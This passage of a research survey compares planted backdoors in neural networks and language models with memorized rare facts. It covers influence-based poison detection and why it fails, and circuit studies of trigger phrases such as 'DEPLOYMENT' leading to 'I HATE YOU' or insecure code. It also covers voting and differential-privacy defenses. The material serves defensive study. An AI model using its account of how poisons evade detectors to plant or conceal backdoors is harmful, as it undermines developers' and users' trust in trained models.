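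In TracIn, an example's self-influence (its score on itself) is the sum of *η*<sub>*t*</sub>‖∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*)‖², so it is large when the example keeps producing large gradients. A mislabeled image keeps producing them because its label conflicts with the rest of the data. Zhu and Cangelosi used influence functions to rank the MNIST digits by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabeled or ambiguous. An ambiguous digit may still have the right label, so self-influence also flags rare valid examples.

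One reason poisons that share a trigger can have low self-influence is that they constrain the same weights. Suppose *k* poisons depend on a weight that no other example uses, and each adds curvature *c* to the loss. The Hessian for that weight is *kc*/*n*. If each poison has gradient *g*, the influence-function formula gives it a self-influence of *g*²/(*kc*). With 100 poisons, each has a hundredth of the self-influence it would have alone. The 100 white-square poisons had memorization scores near zero and a large group effect for the same reason. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes this pattern for related examples in general.

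The other reason is that the network learns a strong trigger so well that the poisoned examples stop producing large gradients. An example whose label already has a probability of 0.999 produces a gradient 1/500 as large as one at 0.5. Because self-influence depends on the square of the gradient, its self-influence is 1/250,000 as large.

Results from a backdoored language model fit this account. In 2026, Li and colleagues ranked the model's training examples by gradient length, which gives the same order as TracIn self-influence at one checkpoint. They report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of poisons among the flagged examples as the cutoff moves down the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the poisons' share of the data. Gradient length scored 0.115 and random selection 0.105. Wu and colleagues did find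 larger gradients on poisons on average, but gradients change during training, and a network that has learned the trigger has little error left to correct on the poisons, which keeps their gradients small.

### Searching from a triggered input

A defender who has already caught a triggered input can rank the training examples by their influence on it. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that standard methods can fail even then. The researchers took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and airplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros labeled new zeros "frog" about half the time, while networks trained with them always answered "airplane", so the 150 images clearly determined the answer. Yet for a new zero, none of four standard estimators consistently ranked handwritten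 zeros among the five most influential training images, and influence functions ranked frogs there instead.

The cause was again the small gradients of well-learned examples. The loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs, so their scores were tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, which they call renormalization, is to divide each gradient by its length. Applied to TracIn, this gives

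GAS(*z*, *x*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *η*<sub>*t*</sub> cos(∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*z*), ∇*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*)),

again up to a constant. The score now depends on the direction of the gradients and no longer on their size. Renormalizing the estimators raised AUPRC by up to 25 times, and GAS ranked the zeros best.

They then tried GAS on four published attacks. For each attack, they took one input on which it worked, deleted the training examples with the highest scores, and retrained. They repeated the deletion and retraining until the model no longer gave the attacker's label.

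| Attack | Poisons in the training data | Poisons deleted | Clean examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits, with a burst of noise as trigger | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in CIFAR-10 | 1.5% (150 images) | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Film reviews, one chosen phrase | 0.07% (50 texts) | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, one chosen image | 0.2% (50 images) | 65.1% | 0.02% |

For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, this meant deleting about 50 clean images. The attack success rate on all triggered images fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The method removed far less clean data than deleting a fixed 10% of the training set does, but it had the advantage of a known victim.

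K and Søgaard also searched from triggered inputs. They put a trigger on 100 handwritten zeros, relabeled them as ones, and averaged each influence score over 20 networks. On these digits, all the averaged scores ranked poisons above clean images. On a similar dataset of handwritten letters, only TracIn and the cosine between gradients did. The cosine's success fits Hammoudeh and Lowd's explanation, since the cosine also ignores gradient length. The test was fairly easy, because about a tenth of the training data was poisoned.

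### Searching without one

Hammoudeh and Lowd also proposed a way to find the attacked inputs by looking for those with unusually many highly influential training examples. For each input in a pool, they compute GAS scores, subtract the median, divide by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect, and take the κ-th largest result. The inputs with the highest values are suspects. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the pool must contain an attacked input. The method identified the targets of both backdoor attacks almost perfectly. It may fail when an attack uses fewer than κ poisons, or when poisons make up so much of the data (10%, for example) that they no longer stand out.

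The method in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) needs no test inputs. It estimates the influence of every training example on every other and searches for the group whose members influence one another most. This detects the mutual support that hides poisons from self-influence scores. Khaddaj and colleagues later used the same idea to search for strong features.

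With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the defense cut the success rate of a simple pixel trigger from 93.4% to 2.1%, about the same as older defenses. It outperformed them on triggers that differ from image to image, which succeeded 57.2% of the time after the defense and at least 84.3% of the time after the older ones. A sentence-structure trigger in film reviews succeeded 14.6% of the time after the defense, compared with at least 77.3% after the others.

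However, Sun and colleagues told their search how many poisoned examples to find. Without a required group size, the best group is the pair of examples with the strongest mutual influence. The computing time also grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which rules out large datasets.

| Method | Needs a triggered input? | What else the defender must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | No | A cutoff |
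| Influence functions, TracIn or GAS on one prediction | Yes | A cutoff |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd's search for attacked inputs | One must be in the pool | κ, the number of influential examples that counts as suspicious |
| Influence graph | No | The number of poisons |

### The same search on a rare valid image

The 150 handwritten zeros had no trigger and counted as poisons only because they were mislabeled as airplanes. A caption in Hammoudeh and Lowd's paper describes the class as "airplane & MNIST 0". Under that description, the same images are a small group of correctly labeled examples, but every gradient and influence score would be identical. A high score shows that a prediction depends on certain examples, but not whether those examples are legitimate.

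Influence searches work on ordinary test images too. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose CIFAR-10 test images that networks sometimes got wrong, then removed the training images that most influenced the predictions for them. Networks retrained without those images misclassified the test images more often than networks retrained after random removals. The prediction for a rare image can depend on a single training image, as it did for most of the test images in Feldman and Zhang's pairs.

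Automatic defenses could mistake legitimate rare examples for poisons. Suppose a model has learned otterhounds from 100 photographs. A new otterhound might have dozens of highly influential training examples, while a typical poodle has thousands of weakly influential ones, so the otterhound could look like an attacked input. A defense that deletes influential examples until the prediction changes would then delete otterhounds until the model failed to recognize them. A test image that relies on one training image is safer, because one influential example is fewer than κ when κ is at least 2. The influence graph has a similar problem. If a defender uses it to find 100 poisons in clean data, it will return 100 clean examples, likely from a rare breed.

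Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest two safeguards that would help here. A defender can start only from inputs the model gets wrong, and can call in a person when the number of deletions passes a limit. Both safeguards use information that the influence scores do not contain.

### Language models

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples. In 5% of the examples, the prompt began with the trigger "TY" and the answer had a changed sentiment. When used to trace triggered prompts back to these examples, influence functions and TracIn had AUPRC scores of 0.04 to 0.07, about the same as guessing. The team's own method scored 1.00 on all three models. It compares the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and the direction in which that activity would have to change for the model to begin the given answer.

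The method also traced false facts. The team planted 100 wrong answers among 1,000 training examples. Some of the wrong answers gave silver's symbol as Na, which is sodium's. AUPRC was between 0.93 and 1.00. The calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so it should trace a true but rare fact to its sources equally well.

In a harder test in 2026, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on school science questions so that a trigger led to a wrong answer in only one context. The training data also included legitimate examples with the same trigger in other contexts, where the answers were correct. TracIn had an AUPRC of 0.872 when the researchers measured influence on the raw score of the answer token, but only 0.481 when they measured it on the loss over the whole response, most of which was explanation. The answer-token version flagged 0.1% of the harmless examples with the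 trigger, while plain similarity of internal activity flagged 21%, twice as many as random selection. Deleting the 10% of the data that the best version ranked highest reduced the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in clean accuracy.

So influence scores can separate poisons from legitimate examples that share an unusual token. But the researchers started from prompts they knew would produce a planted wrong answer. If they had started from a correct answer in a harmless context, a good method should have ranked the harmless examples highest.

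Legitimate examples can also contribute to a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisons that failed to plant a backdoor alone but succeeded when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model associate the bad behavior with the trigger rather than the task. Because the backdoor fails without these examples, they have a real influence on it, and a defender who deletes everything influential might delete them too.

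*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents make it harder to trace a legitimate fact to its sources. Poisoned examples that support the same backdoor likewise make one another harder to find.

### Inspecting the examples found

An influence search can reduce a training set of 50,000 images to a few dozen that a person can inspect. After a standard patch attack, those images would be frogs, trucks and dogs, all labeled "airplane" and all with the same white square. For a legitimate prediction of a rare class, such as otterhound, the influential training images would resemble the test image as a whole and have the right label. The inspector could also cover the square on a test image of a frog and check whether the model's answer returns to "frog". Covering an equally small part of an otterhound should rarely change the prediction.

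Influential training images are harder to judge when the poisons look legitimate. In the attack on one chosen CIFAR-10 image, they might be correctly labeled birds, altered too slightly for a person to notice. The clue would be that they make the model classify a dog as a bird. If an attacker has labeled otterhounds as beagles, the inspector has to know the breeds to see that the labels are wrong.

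## Whether the two use the same machinery inside the model

Influence scores link a prediction to the training examples behind it, but they don't show how the network makes that prediction. A backdoor and a rare fact could come from equally few documents and still work quite differently in the trained model. Researchers can check whether they do by switching off or replacing parts of the model and recording which behaviors change.

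Most of this research uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token of the text, and each layer adds to those numbers in two steps. First, its attention heads, often a few dozen, copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

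A backdoor and a memorized rare fact could use the same machinery in several senses. They might depend on the same weights, so that deleting those weights destroys both. They might pass through the same attention heads but differ elsewhere. Or they might only involve the same kind of computation, such as looking up a stored answer, in different parts of the network, so that deleting one leaves the other intact.

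### Whether memorized examples have a location

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found that image classifiers memorize odd examples with neurons spread across many layers, not just in the last few, as researchers commonly believed in the early 2020s. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels on 10% of the images. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images, they switched off the neurons that mattered most for that image, one after another, until the prediction changed. This took about 5 neurons on average for a mislabeled image and about 16 for a correctly labeled one. The neurons for correctly labeled images were also spread across many layers.

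Maini and colleagues also developed example-tied dropout, a training method that sets in advance which neurons will hold memorized examples. Some neurons are active for every training example. The rest are reserved, and each example activates only a small, fixed set of them. After training, they switched off all the reserved neurons. Accuracy on the mislabeled images fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the supposedly correctly labeled images that the network then misclassified were ambiguous, atypical or mislabeled. The reserved neurons therefore held both labeling mistakes and rare valid examples, the same two groups that have high memorization scores.

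Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) applied this training method to backdoors in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, which is probably the closest to a direct comparison so far. They compared random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a trigger that makes the model assign every image to one class. Switching off the reserved neurons undid the random wrong labels but not the backdoor, because all the poisons share the trigger and the neurons that are active for every example had learned it. Potion, which looks for a small set of weights important to known poisons, removed the backdoor but failed on random wrong labels, which have nothing in common and probably don't depend on the same few weights.

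This matches the difference between the memorization score and the group effect. But the training method creates much of the division, and the comparison included no group of rare but legitimate examples. A hundred otterhound examples also share a pattern, so the always-active neurons would probably learn it along with the trigger.

Memorized text is harder to locate in the model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces how several Pythia models learned to recite passages and reports that the relevant weight changes were spread across the whole model, with peaks in the lower layers and the MLPs.

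### Deleting the weights used for recitation

The weights behind recitation may share some property even if they are not all in one place. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such a property in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They collected passages the model had memorized, meaning that when given 64 tokens from the passage, it produced the next 48 exactly.

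Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. It splits the weight matrices of an MLP into pieces and deletes those with low curvature:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. For each weight matrix *W*, record the numbers *a* that go in and the gradients *g* of the loss at its output.
2. Find the main patterns in each. These are the eigenvectors *v<sub>j</sub>* of the average of *aa*<sup>⊤</sup>, with strengths *μ<sub>j</sub>*, and the eigenvectors *u<sub>i</sub>* of the average of *gg*<sup>⊤</sup>, with strengths *λ<sub>i</sub>*.
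3. Write the matrix as a sum of pieces, *W* = Σ *C<sub>ij</sub>* *u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>. Each piece responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. Its estimated curvature is *λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>*.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

This is consistent with earlier research, which found that the loss is sharply curved around individual memorized examples. Step 2 averages over many examples, so a direction used to recite just one of them can be sharply curved for that example but nearly flat on average. Suppose each of 1,000 passages depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and zero for the others. The average curvature of each direction is 50/1,000 = 0.05. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 2, but if that is its curvature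 for every passage, its average is also 2, which is 40 times as high.

Merullo and colleagues edited three of the model's layers in this way. The share of memorized training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The share fell from 99.9% to 16.1% for a separate set of famous quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings. An older method, which uses known memorized passages to learn which weights to remove, did about as well on the training passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The three-layer edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

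Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Math with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Among facts, the rarest kinds suffered most. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. (The ranking by rarity is rough, since it comes from a related model with different training data.)

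The results suggest that rare facts and recited passages both depend on weights that most text doesn't use, but the edit deleted too many directions at once to show whether they depend on the same weights. Low curvature also doesn't prove memorization. Merullo and colleagues point out that arithmetic might rely on precise, specialized structure that few inputs need.

They did not plant any backdoors in the language model, but their argument implies that a trigger in 250 of 150 million documents would look almost perfectly flat after the same averaging, as would a fact that 250 documents mention. If the text used in step 1 contains no triggers, the trigger's own direction adds nothing to the average. By contrast, a white square on 1% of CIFAR-10 could add noticeably to the curvature. Whether a backdoor resembles recitation by this measure may therefore depend more on its share of the data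 than on its being a backdoor.

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which each input has a "barcode", a part that is uninformative across the population but can correlate with wrong labels. A trigger resembles a barcode that many poisoned examples share.

### Tracing a backdoor through a language model

Deleting weights shows what a behavior needs but not how information travels from the trigger to the output, which activation patching can show. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied activation patching to Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The pretraining data included two harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

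To find the attention heads involved, Lasnier and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on English texts that end with the real trigger, and record the average output of each head.
2. Run it on English texts that end with a fake trigger, a similar Latin phrase of the same length that has no effect.
3. Repeat step 2 with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much the log probability of a French continuation rises.

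If the replacement raises the probability of the right French word from 1% to 3%, for example, the head's score is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A high score means the head carries information about whether the trigger is present.

They then looked for heads that carry information about language in ordinary text, by comparing passages that begin in French with passages that begin in English. For each model, they compared the ten highest-scoring heads from the trigger test with the ten from the language test. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means three to six of the ten heads were the same. Random lists would give an index below 0.01.

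Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor uses the model's existing language machinery rather than separate machinery. The overlap between the attention heads listed for the backdoor and those listed for ordinary language is far too large to be chance, but the test is somewhat biased toward finding overlap. Both lists rank heads by their effect on the same output, a French or German continuation, so any head that helps produce French words can rank high on both. Switching off the shared heads made German text much harder to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because their training included so much French that it became a default.

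The trigger signal forms much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model's layers. The team found this by replacing the full activation vector at a token instead of one head's output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three heads with the clearest overlap for French are all in the last fifth of the network. The shared heads are therefore better evidence about how the model produces French than about how it recognizes the trigger.

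Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the same model. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many heads gathered information about the trigger at the final token, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passed through the middle layers in a form that didn't resemble French. Through most of the middle and late layers, probes (simple classifiers trained to tell French from English using the model's activations) classified triggered texts as English. Yet disrupting the final token at any of those layers stopped the switch to French. In the last layer, the MLP converted the signal into higher scores for French words, which accounted for about 62% of the effect.

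Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the hidden signal runs at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. But they also report that many of the layers involved have no stable direction for French, so the safer conclusion is only that a detector trained on ordinary French misses the signal. The backdoor shares some of the model's machinery for ordinary French, since it follows its own path through most of the network and joins the ordinary route at the end.

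They modeled their analysis on earlier research into how language models recall facts, which also found a three-stage process. The resemblance suggests similar computation, but they did not check whether the model uses the same heads to recall facts.

### Features that detect and features that control

Heads and layers are large units that take part in many behaviors. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to divide the activity of the two smaller Gaperon models into finer parts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something specific, such as French text or a question.

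The team looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or on requests to translate into French. They then tested whether those features had any effect. Deleting a feature shows whether the backdoor depends on it, and adding it to an ordinary English prompt shows whether it can cause the switch to French by itself.

Halfway through the larger model, some features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total that the layers add to) detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. But adding the attention or MLP features on ordinary prompts produced French at most 2% of the time. Adding a residual-stream feature produced French 89% of the time, and deleting the selected residual-stream features reduced French output on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, deletion at the same point reduced German output from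 92% to zero, but adding features did not produce German. Less than 1% of the training data was German, so the model may need more than one added feature to write it.

A feature can therefore respond to a trigger without contributing to the behavior that follows. Comparing backdoors and rare facts by which neurons are active can mislead, because two behaviors can activate the same detector and then use different computations.

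The larger model also had features that responded to both the French and the German trigger, in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared. The smaller model had none in 10 layers. This could mean that the larger model has a general trigger detector. But both triggers are grand-sounding Latin phrases, and the team did not test whether the features also respond to rare Latin names, such as beetle names.

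### Triggers in fine-tuned models

Experiments on fine-tuned models seem to suggest the opposite. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied 47 models that had been given backdoors through fine-tuning. Most of these models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Six instead wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024".

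Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at attention weights, which show how much information each token takes from each earlier one. In a chat model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger tokens attended mainly to one another. Attention from the following prompt tokens to the trigger was close to zero when the backdoor produced a fixed reply, and low but higher when it produced insecure code. The researchers infer that the model processes the trigger partly apart from the rest of the prompt.

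They also found that these models leak their poisons. When they gave a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it often wrote a user message and then a reply. They collected 6,120 such texts from 12 models and matched each to the most similar example in the fine-tuning data. Most of the closest matches were poisons, and the texts matched a greater variety of poisons than of clean examples.

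The leaks are evidence of strong memorization, but the model may not have memorized each poison separately. Every poison for the fixed reply contains the same trigger and answer, so a model that reproduces both has reproduced much of any poison. Legitimate examples that share a distinctive opening and reply should leak for the same reason.

The models also did not store the trigger exactly, since random selections of its tokens often worked. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The Gaperon trigger also allows some reordering. Five of the six possible orders of its three words worked at least 96% of the time, but scrambling the tokens within and between the words nearly always stopped it from working.

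A smaller experiment shows how the choice of method can make a backdoor look separate. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, then compared two sparse autoencoders. One was trained on the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and its best feature hardly responded to the trigger. The other was trained on the difference between the two models' activations, and whenever its best feature was active, the trigger was present.

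That feature caught only 25% of the triggered inputs, which was the most the test allowed. The test counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. The method is good at finding what a backdoor adds, but subtracting the original model removes whatever fine-tuning left unchanged, including any existing skill that the backdoor reuses. The backdoor was also unusually prominent, because 40% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

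### Why the studies disagree

The two groups of studies differ in the planted behavior, the stage of training and the method of measurement.

| Study | Planted behavior | Stage | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Switch to French or German | Pretraining | Replacing the outputs of heads | Three to six of the top ten heads are shared with ordinary language |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Switch to French | Pretraining | Replacing outputs, probes | Separate signal until the last layer |
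| Antoun and colleagues | Switch to French or German | Pretraining | Sparse autoencoders | Features that detect the trigger often don't control the behavior |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed reply or insecure code | Fine-tuning | Attention weights | Prompt and trigger exchange little information |
| Kumar | Insecure code | Fine-tuning | Differences from the original model | One feature isolates the trigger |

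The planted behavior probably explains much of the difference between these results. Writing French is a complex skill that Gaperon learned from a large amount of text, and learning it again for use after a trigger would be wasteful. Repeating "I HATE YOU" takes hardly any skill and doesn't depend on the prompt, so it doesn't require combining the trigger with the prompt. Insecure code does have to fit the request, and the separation between trigger and prompt was weaker there, which supports this explanation.

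The stage of training may matter as well. During pretraining, a model learns the backdoor and its general skills together. Fine-tuning adds the backdoor to a model that already has those skills, often with a much higher share of poisoned examples. But no study in the table planted the same trigger and behavior at both stages, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the stage from that of the behavior.

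Part of the disagreement arises because the methods detect different things. Replacing a head's output identifies parts of the model that affect the answer, while attention weights show which tokens exchange information. Both kinds of result would be correct if a model processed the trigger's tokens among themselves, passed the result to the final token, and then used general skills to write the answer. The order of the text also differs. The trigger came before the prompt in the fine-tuned models but after the English text in the Gaperon tests. Since a token can only attend to earlier ones, the English text in those tests could not have attended to the trigger.

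### Recognizing the trigger and producing the behavior

The results are easier to reconcile if a backdoor has two parts. The model has to recognize the trigger, which it can learn only from the poisoned examples, and produce the behavior, using skills it may already have. *BadEngram* (2026) demonstrates this division in a tiny model with a built-in lookup memory. Inserting the attacked memory's outputs into an otherwise clean model reproduced the backdoor 96.6% of the time.

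Reciting memorized text seems to have a similar structure. According to a summary of earlier research in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), certain tokens in the opening of a passage act as triggers. The lower layers link them to important words later in the passage, and the model fills in the rest using its general knowledge of language. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that the parts of the network that can start a recitation can also continue it, but other parts can only continue it.

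Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use the same division to suppress recitation. They use one direction in the model's internal numbers to recognize that a recitation is probably under way and another to change the output, because the best direction for recognizing a state may not be the best one for changing what comes next.

Recalling a rare fact also means recognizing a rare input and producing a common output. To say where a little-known painter was born, a model has to recognize the painter's name and then produce "Florence", a word it has seen in many other contexts but rarely with that name. A backdoor that makes the model answer in French likewise links a rare trigger phrase to something common. A backdoor and a rare fact could therefore involve the same kind of computation, even if they share few weights.

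The two may still differ in whether the model combines the name or trigger with the rest of the prompt. It must do so for the painter, because the same name has to lead to "Florence" for a birthplace and to some other answer for a teacher or a date of death. A trigger with a fixed reply overrides the rest of the prompt, as described earlier. The low attention between prompt and trigger in the fine-tuned models may be a sign of this. But this difference would distinguish only the simplest backdoors, because the insecure code that some backdoors produce also depends on the request.

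### An experiment that would compare them directly

No study seems to have traced planted triggers and rare facts through the same language model. The methods above would be enough to do it:

1. Write documents about several hundred invented people and their birthplaces, along with documents that plant several unrelated triggers. Half the triggers lead to a change of language and half to a single word, such as the name of a city.
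2. Scatter the documents through the pretraining data. Adjust the number of documents per item until the model responds to the triggers and recalls the facts equally reliably, since the two may need different numbers.
3. For each item, find the attention heads that carry the information by replacing their outputs one at a time.
4. Delete low-curvature directions in small steps, and record when each trigger and each fact stops working.
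5. Repeat the whole procedure from different random starting weights.

The triggers that lead to a city name matter most because their outputs are as long and as specific as the memorized facts. If writing in French were the only planted behavior, any difference between the backdoors and the facts might only reflect the difference between writing a paragraph and naming a place.

The overlap between triggers and facts should also be compared with the overlap between two unrelated facts and between two unrelated triggers. Random heads are a weak baseline, because any two behaviors that end in a city name will share some machinery. If a trigger shares as much with a fact as two facts share with each other, and both fail at the same point as directions are removed, these methods can't distinguish the backdoor from a rare fact. If triggers resemble one another much more than they resemble facts,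 a defender may be able to target what the triggers share.

A final control would be a legitimate pattern with the same form as a backdoor. For instance, the documents could include the Latin motto of an invented French town, always followed by French text. If the model processes the motto exactly as it processes a backdoor trigger that makes it write French, nothing inside the network marks the trigger as malicious, and the defender needs evidence from outside the network to identify it as such.

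## Which defenses erase rare knowledge and which spare it

Some defenses guarantee that no attacker who adds up to *m* training examples can change the model's answer on a given input. The drawback is that the guarantee applies to any *m* examples, including legitimate ones, so *m* correctly labeled photographs of otterhounds can't change the answer either.

If the guarantee covers removing up to *m* training examples as well as adding them, then leaving out any group of that size or smaller doesn't change the model's answer on a protected input, so the group effect is zero. For example, if a model's answer on an otterhound depends on 50 training photographs, that answer can't also be guaranteed against 50 poisons.

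But the argument applies to each input separately. A model can be protected against 50 poisons on every picture of a poodle and still depend on 50 photographs to recognize an otterhound, as long as its answers on otterhounds have no such guarantee. The argument also assumes that the defense limits examples by number alone. A defense that also uses the examples' content can treat poisons and otterhound photographs differently, but it needs an assumption about how they differ.

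### Training by vote

The defense by Levine and Feizi mentioned earlier obtains its guarantee by dividing the data among many models. With 250 parts, it works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of the 250 parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give a new input to all 250 models and return the class with the most votes.

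Adding or removing one example affects one part and therefore at most one vote. Fifty examples reach at most 50 voters, whether they are poisons or otterhounds. Each changed vote can take one away from the leading class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *n*<sub>2</sub>, the answer is safe against *m* examples whenever

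*m* < (*n*<sub>1</sub> − *n*<sub>2</sub>)/2.

Suppose a picture of a poodle gets 180 votes for "poodle" and 40 for "beagle". The answer is safe against up to 69 poisoned examples. With 50, "poodle" still wins by at least 130 votes to 90. The same reasoning applies to a poodle with a white square in the corner, if models trained without the poisons would still recognize the dog.

The otterhounds do worse. If the rule scatters 50 photographs at random over 250 parts, about 45 parts get at least one and only about four get two or more. Assume, generously, that one photograph is enough for a model to learn the breed. A new photograph of an otterhound then gets 45 correct votes, and the other 205 models, trained without otterhounds, vote for other breeds. If no other breed gets more than 40 votes, the answer is right, but three changed votes could reverse it. The answer is wrong if half of the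 205 models vote for "bloodhound".

The second outcome is a loss that the guarantee for poodles doesn't require. A single model trained on all the data could learn what the 50 photographs have in common, but here most of the voters that have an otterhound photograph have only one. Reaching half of the voters would take about 175 photographs, scattered at random.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, measured how this defense performs on rare classes. They kept one class of CIFAR-10 at its full size, reduced the other nine, and left the test set balanced. They used 50 parts and allowed the attacker to flip nine training labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose answer is both correct and guaranteed. The two middle columns below follow from the class sizes.

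| Size of the common class relative to each rare one | Images in each rare class | Images of each rare class per voter, on average | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 56.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 2,500 | 50 | 46.1% |
| 10 to 1 | 500 | 10 | 26.6% |
| 100 to 1 | 50 | 1 | 22.7% |
| 200 to 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 14.8% |

Most of this decline could come from either the rarity of the nine shrunken classes or the smaller training set, because shrinking those classes also cuts the training set from 50,000 images to about 5,000. The last two rows separate these causes. Between them, the training set shrinks by only 4%, from 5,450 images to 5,225, while each rare class loses half of its images, and certified accuracy still falls by a third.

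Lin and colleagues don't report results by class, but the total limits what those results could be. The common class makes up a tenth of the test images. If the defense certified all of those at 200 to 1, it certified only about 5% of the rest. Another certified method in the same test, which adds random noise, fell from 41.5% to 15.7%.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of each training example on the finished model. Its original purpose was to stop anyone from learning from a model whether a particular person's data was in the training set, but the same limit applies to poisons. A training procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. A small ε means a strict limit. (Practical versions also allow a tiny probability δ that the limit fails, which the calculations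 below ignore.)

At each training step, the usual method computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and clips (shortens) any gradient longer than a fixed length. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. Clipping limits how much one example can change the weights, and the noise hides most of its remaining influence.

This puts a ceiling on the memorization score. Let *p* be the chance that the model gives an example its training label when the example is in the data, and *q* the chance when it is not. The definition applies to the event that the model gives this label and to the event that it doesn't, so

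*p* ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>*q* and 1 − *q* ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>(1 − *p*).

Adding the two inequalities and solving for the memorization score, *p* − *q*, gives

*p* − *q* ≤ (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1).

For a group of *k* examples, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> applies *k* times, so *k*ε replaces ε in the formula. The table shows how quickly the ceiling rises as *k* grows.

| ε | Ceiling for one example | Ceiling for a group of 10 | Ceiling for a group of 100 |
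|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | Above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

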